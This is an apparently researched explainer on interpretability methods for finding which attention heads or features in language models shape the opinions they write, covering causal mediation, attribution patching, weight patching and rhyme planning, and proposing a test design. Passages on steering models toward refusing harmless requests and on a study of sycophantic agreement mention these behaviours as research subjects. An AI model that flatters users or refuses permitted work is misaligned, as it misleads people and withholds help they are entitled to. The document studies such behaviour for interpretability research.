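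Scoring finished responses takes much less computation than sampling new ones and judging them. With 50 pairs of prompts and 1,024 heads, scoring both responses for every head takes 102,400 runs, but each run processes a finished response in a single pass.

*Attribution patching* is faster still. It estimates the effect of replacing *z* from the gradient, which measures how much the difference in log-probability would change if *z* changed slightly:

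change in IE ≈ ∇[log π(*r*′ | *p*) − log π(*r* | *p*)] · (*z*′ − *z*)

The gradient is with respect to *z*. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for all heads at once. The approximation is less accurate in the first and last layers. (The paper prints the last bracket as *z* − *z*′, which would reverse the ranking. This is probably a misprint, because heads chosen by the two methods worked about equally well.)

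Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried a version that replaces each head's output with zeros and needs no contrasting prompt.

### What Generative Causal Mediation found

The researchers tested three tasks on chat versions of SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. They tried to make the models write less flattering critiques, refuse harmless requests, and answer in verse instead of prose. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts.

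After ranking the heads, they steered the highest-ranked ones and had Llama-3.1-70B judge the new text. A response counted as a success only if it received the top score for the intended change, for relevance and for fluency, which guards against interventions that change the text but make it irrelevant or less fluent. For the haiku task, the judge agreed with one human annotator on 82% of examples.

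The success rates below are averages across all three models and tasks, three steering methods, ten steering strengths and twelve shares of heads. They come from the February 2026 version of the paper, which the researchers revised in April.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| GCM with activation patching | 0.40 |
| GCM with attribution patching | 0.40 |
| probes | 0.34 |
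| at random | 0.27 |
| GCM with outputs set to zero | 0.26 |

These averages understate the benefit of a good ranking, because they include settings where every head was steered and the ranking makes no difference. The reported significance levels are harder to trust, because the comparisons between methods treat 3,240 settings as independent when all of them use the same three sets of 50 prompts.

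The benefit also varied by task. The next table averages the three models' results for steering with a difference of means.

| Task | GCM with activation patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| less flattering critique | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| refusal | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| verse | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

For verse, steering the heads chosen by GCM succeeded more than twice as often as steering random heads. For critiques, GCM raised the success rate by less than a third, because random heads already did well. Steering a random 3% of heads could make all 50 critiques less flattering. If almost any small group of heads can change an opinion, successful steering is weak evidence of where the opinion comes from.

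In some models and tasks, steering every head at once was also about as effective as steering only the selected ones. The versions of GCM that found the smallest effective groups of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This loss casts some doubt on the idea that these heads are specific to the intended behaviour.

Steering toward critiques also transferred poorly to new material. When the researchers applied it to prompts in which an expert on language processing shares a professional opinion, it succeeded in only 10% to 30% of cases, compared with 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. This is a reason not to treat the heads GCM chose as general heads for critical opinions. It doesn't prove that they were the wrong heads for poems, because criticising a poem is rather different from disagreeing with an expert.

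The heads may not even be the source of the model's own opinion of a haiku. The two prompts contain the same poem and differ only in how the user feels about it, so a head that passes "hate" on to later positions would score highly without evaluating the poem. To find where the model evaluates a restaurant, researchers would need to change the evidence about the restaurant and keep the user's attitude the same.

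The judge is asked whether the steered response offers more suggestions or points out more flaws than the original, which also doesn't isolate any one aspect. In one example, the original response called the poem's imagery strong, while the steered one criticized the lines as disconnected but still called one of them lovely. A steered response could also pass by offering more suggestions, whatever it said about the imagery.

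### How style words can dominate the score

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log π(*r* | *p*) = Σ log π(*r*ₜ | *p*, all earlier tokens of *r*), summed over *t*

The sum gives no extra weight to tokens that carry the opinion. Suppose the original response is "The food was superb, and the service was quick" and the contrasting one is "Ugh, the food was bland, and the service was quick". The table gives invented changes in log-probability from patching each of two heads. Neither patch changes the probability of the original response.

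| Part of the contrasting response | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| "Ugh," | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| "the food was" | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| "bland," | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| "and the service was quick" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| total | +2.2 | +1.3 |

GCM would rank head A, the head for grumpy openings, above head B, the head for the verdict on the food. But head A makes "bland" only about 1.2 times as likely, while head B makes it 3.3 times as likely.

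Longer responses make this worse. The responses in the GCM experiments had about 128 tokens. If a patch adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each of 120 tokens because those tokens fit a critic's style, the total is 2.4, twice what head B adds at "bland".

The fixed text also affects how much of the patch's effect is measured at the verdict. By the time the model reaches "bland", it has already read "Ugh", which makes a negative word likely with or without the patch. A head could therefore have a large effect when the model writes freely but add little to the score at "bland".

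Comparing responses that differ only in the verdict, such as "The food was bland" and "The food was superb", would remove the effect of style words. The log-probabilities of the tokens before the verdict would cancel exactly, leaving the log-probability of "bland" minus that of "superb", which is a logit difference. Controlling the style completely would therefore reduce the comparison to the one-word experiment, with all its limits, including that it can't handle complaints that have no verdict word.

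A compromise is to write many pairs of responses that express the same two opinions in different words and styles, then average each head's scores across the pairs. The effects of style words that differ at random between pairs would tend to cancel, while a head that affects the opinion should score high on most pairs.

### Attribution pooled over a response

Instead of ranking heads by patching, researchers can calculate how much each input word or internal feature contributes to every generated token and combine the results. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a model's feed-forward layers. The contribution of feature *j* to a response of *T* tokens is

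*a*ⱼ = (1/*T*) × Σ *h*ⱼ × ∂ℓₜ/∂*h*ⱼ, summed over the *T* tokens

where *h*ⱼ is the feature's activation and ℓₜ is the logit of token *t* minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

In one experiment, researchers had Qwen3-8B write 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions, then compared the answers by meaning and by attribution. Groups of answers that were similar by one measure often varied by the other. If the same holds for reviews, "the staff ignored us" and "the service was slow" may express the same opinion but depend on different features, so an explanation of one sentence might not apply to the other.

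Averaging over the whole response understates features that strongly affect only a few tokens. A feature that adds 1.2 to the logit of "bland" and nothing to the other tokens of a 128-token response has an average contribution of only 0.009, less than half that of a feature that adds 0.02 to every token's logit. Cho and colleagues also include only features at positions in the prompt, so they would miss an evaluation that the model forms halfway through a review.

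In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) measure how much each word of the prompt contributes to the log-probability of the whole response, the same sum that GCM uses. They had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and explain their answers, then compared which words of the question mattered for the answer with which mattered for the explanation.

The answers and explanations often relied on different words. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the word importances for the answer and those for the explanation was 0.18 when measured by blanking out words at random and observing the effect. A gradient-based method gave 0.42, so the choice of attribution method matters a good deal. Like the answers and explanations, a review's verdict and its stated reasons could depend on different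 parts of the prompt, and a single list of important words for the whole review would then mix the two.

Measuring each word's contribution separately also misses interactions between words. In "we waited an hour", neither "waited" nor "hour" is a complaint, and most of the effect comes from the combination. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) explains this problem and addresses it by calculating how much one word influences the contribution of another. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 150-word text has more than 11,000 pairs of words, before any analysis of the model's internals.

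TimpaTeks also searches the text rather than the model's components. It uses likelihood or activation similarity to find the words to change. Likelihood has the same weakness here as in GCM, because an unusual word isn't necessarily evaluative. Activation similarity might find words whose activations resemble those of a known complaint, but it would still take an intervention to show that the model used this similarity to write the complaint.

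### Patching between ordinary texts

Li and colleagues patched clean activations into a noisy run. In *clean-to-clean* patching, both runs process ordinary text. The two prompts might be identical except that the waiters are attentive in one and rude in the other. Because the patched activation comes from a normal run, it is less likely to make the model produce gibberish. GCM uses clean-to-clean patching, since "I love this haiku" and "I hate this haiku" are both normal prompts.

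Clean prompts can still differ in ways researchers don't intend. If the rude waiters work in a cheap café and the attentive ones in a hotel, the patch carries information about price too. The method also doesn't determine how to score the output, so for a long review, researchers have to choose between sampling many texts and measuring the probability of a few fixed ones.

Circuits can vary between examples of the same simple task, as well as between prompt templates. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers. He measured each connection's importance as the average change in performance when he disrupted it. This measure has the same form as Δₐ(*c*) but uses the next token as the output. He repeated this for 64 combinations of number lengths. The importance rankings fell into roughly five groups, so the model seems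 to handle, for example, a long number plus a short one differently from a short number plus a long one. Circuits for complaints about waiters and complaints about food might differ just as much.

How a user applies pressure can also affect which parts of the model shape the opinions it writes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared users who state a specific wrong answer with users who only push back against a right one. The heads involved in the two settings overlapped in only 4 of 10 cases, a difference that testing one kind of pressure would have missed. Several of the heads for general pushback strongly encoded the original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress that answer rather than promote another.

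### Patching weights

A component can affect the output by passing on information that other components produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these components from the source of the information. They copy the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and keep the input the same. If the base model then behaves more like the tuned one, those weights probably hold part of what instruction tuning added.

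To avoid scoring whole texts, they first extract a vector for an instruction, such as an instruction to write entirely in capitals. The outcome *F* is the similarity between that vector and the model's activation at a chosen layer and position. The effect of component *c* is the average of

[*F*(base model with tuned *c*) − *F*(base model)] / [*F*(tuned model) − *F*(base model)]

so a value of 1 means that copying one component closed the whole gap.

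In the capitals task on Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified more neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered much less of that ability than restoring the early neurons did. This is consistent with early neurons forming the instruction signal and middle heads passing it on.

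An attention head that reads the sentiment stored at a comma may be essential to a complaint about the service even if it didn't produce the evaluation. Activation patching alone would flag that head but might miss the components that stored the sentiment there.

Testing every neuron exactly took about 20 days for Llama-2-13B, compared with 28 seconds for a gradient approximation. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in a 3-billion-parameter model but on only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter one, so the approximation works better as a first screening than as a final result.

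All six tasks in the main experiments concern format, such as adding a title or avoiding commas, and a program can check whether the text follows the instruction. The researchers chose these tasks because the other instructions they considered gave vectors too weak to use.

For opinions, the argument would be circular if *F* measured similarity to a sentiment direction. A high score would show that a component affects the internal sentiment representation, but not how that representation relates to the opinion expressed in the text. Sun and colleagues can check their results against the format of the generated text, but an equivalent check for opinions would require reviews whose opinions have been judged.

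### When future text is a single word

Researchers can sometimes locate content in a model's activations long before the model writes it. *Where's the Plan?* reports little success with ordinary text but more with rhyming couplets. After a first line that ends in "fright", the second line should end in a word like "night". The researchers replaced activations from the first line with activations from a line that ended in "fear", then counted how many second lines rhymed with "fear".

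In Gemma-3-27B, patching the word "fright" worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. From there, patching the line break began to work, peaking at 63% of second lines at layer 33. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the word to the line break, then use the copy at the end of the next line.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of this copying. When the researchers replaced only the information that these heads carry from the rhyme word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of second lines, about 90% of the peak. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. A search that tests 1,024 heads one at a time, like the one described above, could therefore use a million responses and miss such a mechanism completely.

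This experiment was possible because the outcome is one word in a known place, a pronouncing dictionary can score it, and the effect is very large. The researchers needed only 100 sampled lines per condition, from five pairs of prompts. Because there were so few pairs, the 95% interval for the peak is wide, from 48% to 78%.

The same study also shows that a probe can succeed at a position that isn't the source of the output. Probes could predict the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models too, but patching there had almost no effect, and those models kept producing the original rhyme word.

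An opinion of the service can appear anywhere in a review, and looking up words in a dictionary isn't enough to tell whether a sentence expresses it. If a model does determine the opinion before writing it, this may happen at a comma, at the word "service" or at the end of the prompt, and the position may vary between reviews.

### Designing a test for one aspect

A convincing test would combine the cheap methods with a direct measurement of sampled text:

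1. *Change one aspect.* Write pairs of prompts that contain the same facts about a restaurant except for the service. Keep the user's attitude, the length and the style the same.
2. *Measure the other aspects.* Include the food, the price and the atmosphere in every prompt and score the model's opinion of each. Use the same design with the food as the changed aspect, to check that the selected components aren't simply general carriers of sentiment.
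3. *Hold back some wordings.* Choose the components with one set of prompts and responses, then test them on new restaurants and new wordings. Include complaints that never name the service or use a negative adjective.
4. *Let the model write.* Patch the selected components, sample full reviews and have judges score them blind. Record fluency and how often each aspect appears.

Log-probabilities can narrow the candidates before step 4. Suppose 20 groups of heads remain. Testing them alongside 20 random groups of the same size and an unpatched model would require 41 conditions, or 41,000 responses at 1,000 per condition. Groups are better candidates than single heads because of the rhyme result, and the random groups are necessary because of the haiku result.

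The test also needs a standard for deciding that the food score stayed the same. A change that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small. With 1,000 responses per condition and a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error for a change in score is about 0.07. If the service score falls by 0.5 and the food score changes by 0.02, any effect on the food score is probably smaller than 0.1. With 40 responses per condition, the margin would be about 0.35, so a large effect on the food score would still be possible.

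Researchers already have some of the materials. For example, Rafiuddin and colleagues' edits reverse the opinion of one aspect and usually preserve the opinions of other aspects, so they could supply contrasting evidence for the prompts.

None of the studies described here meets all four requirements. GCM comes closest, since it uses pairs that differ in one word, is tested on new material and evaluates sampled text. But its pairs change the user's attitude and not the evidence, and its judge doesn't score separate aspects. The rhyme study has a more precise intervention and an outcome that is hard to dispute, but it measures rhyme, not opinion. Li and colleagues studied separate aspects, but their model answered with a single label.
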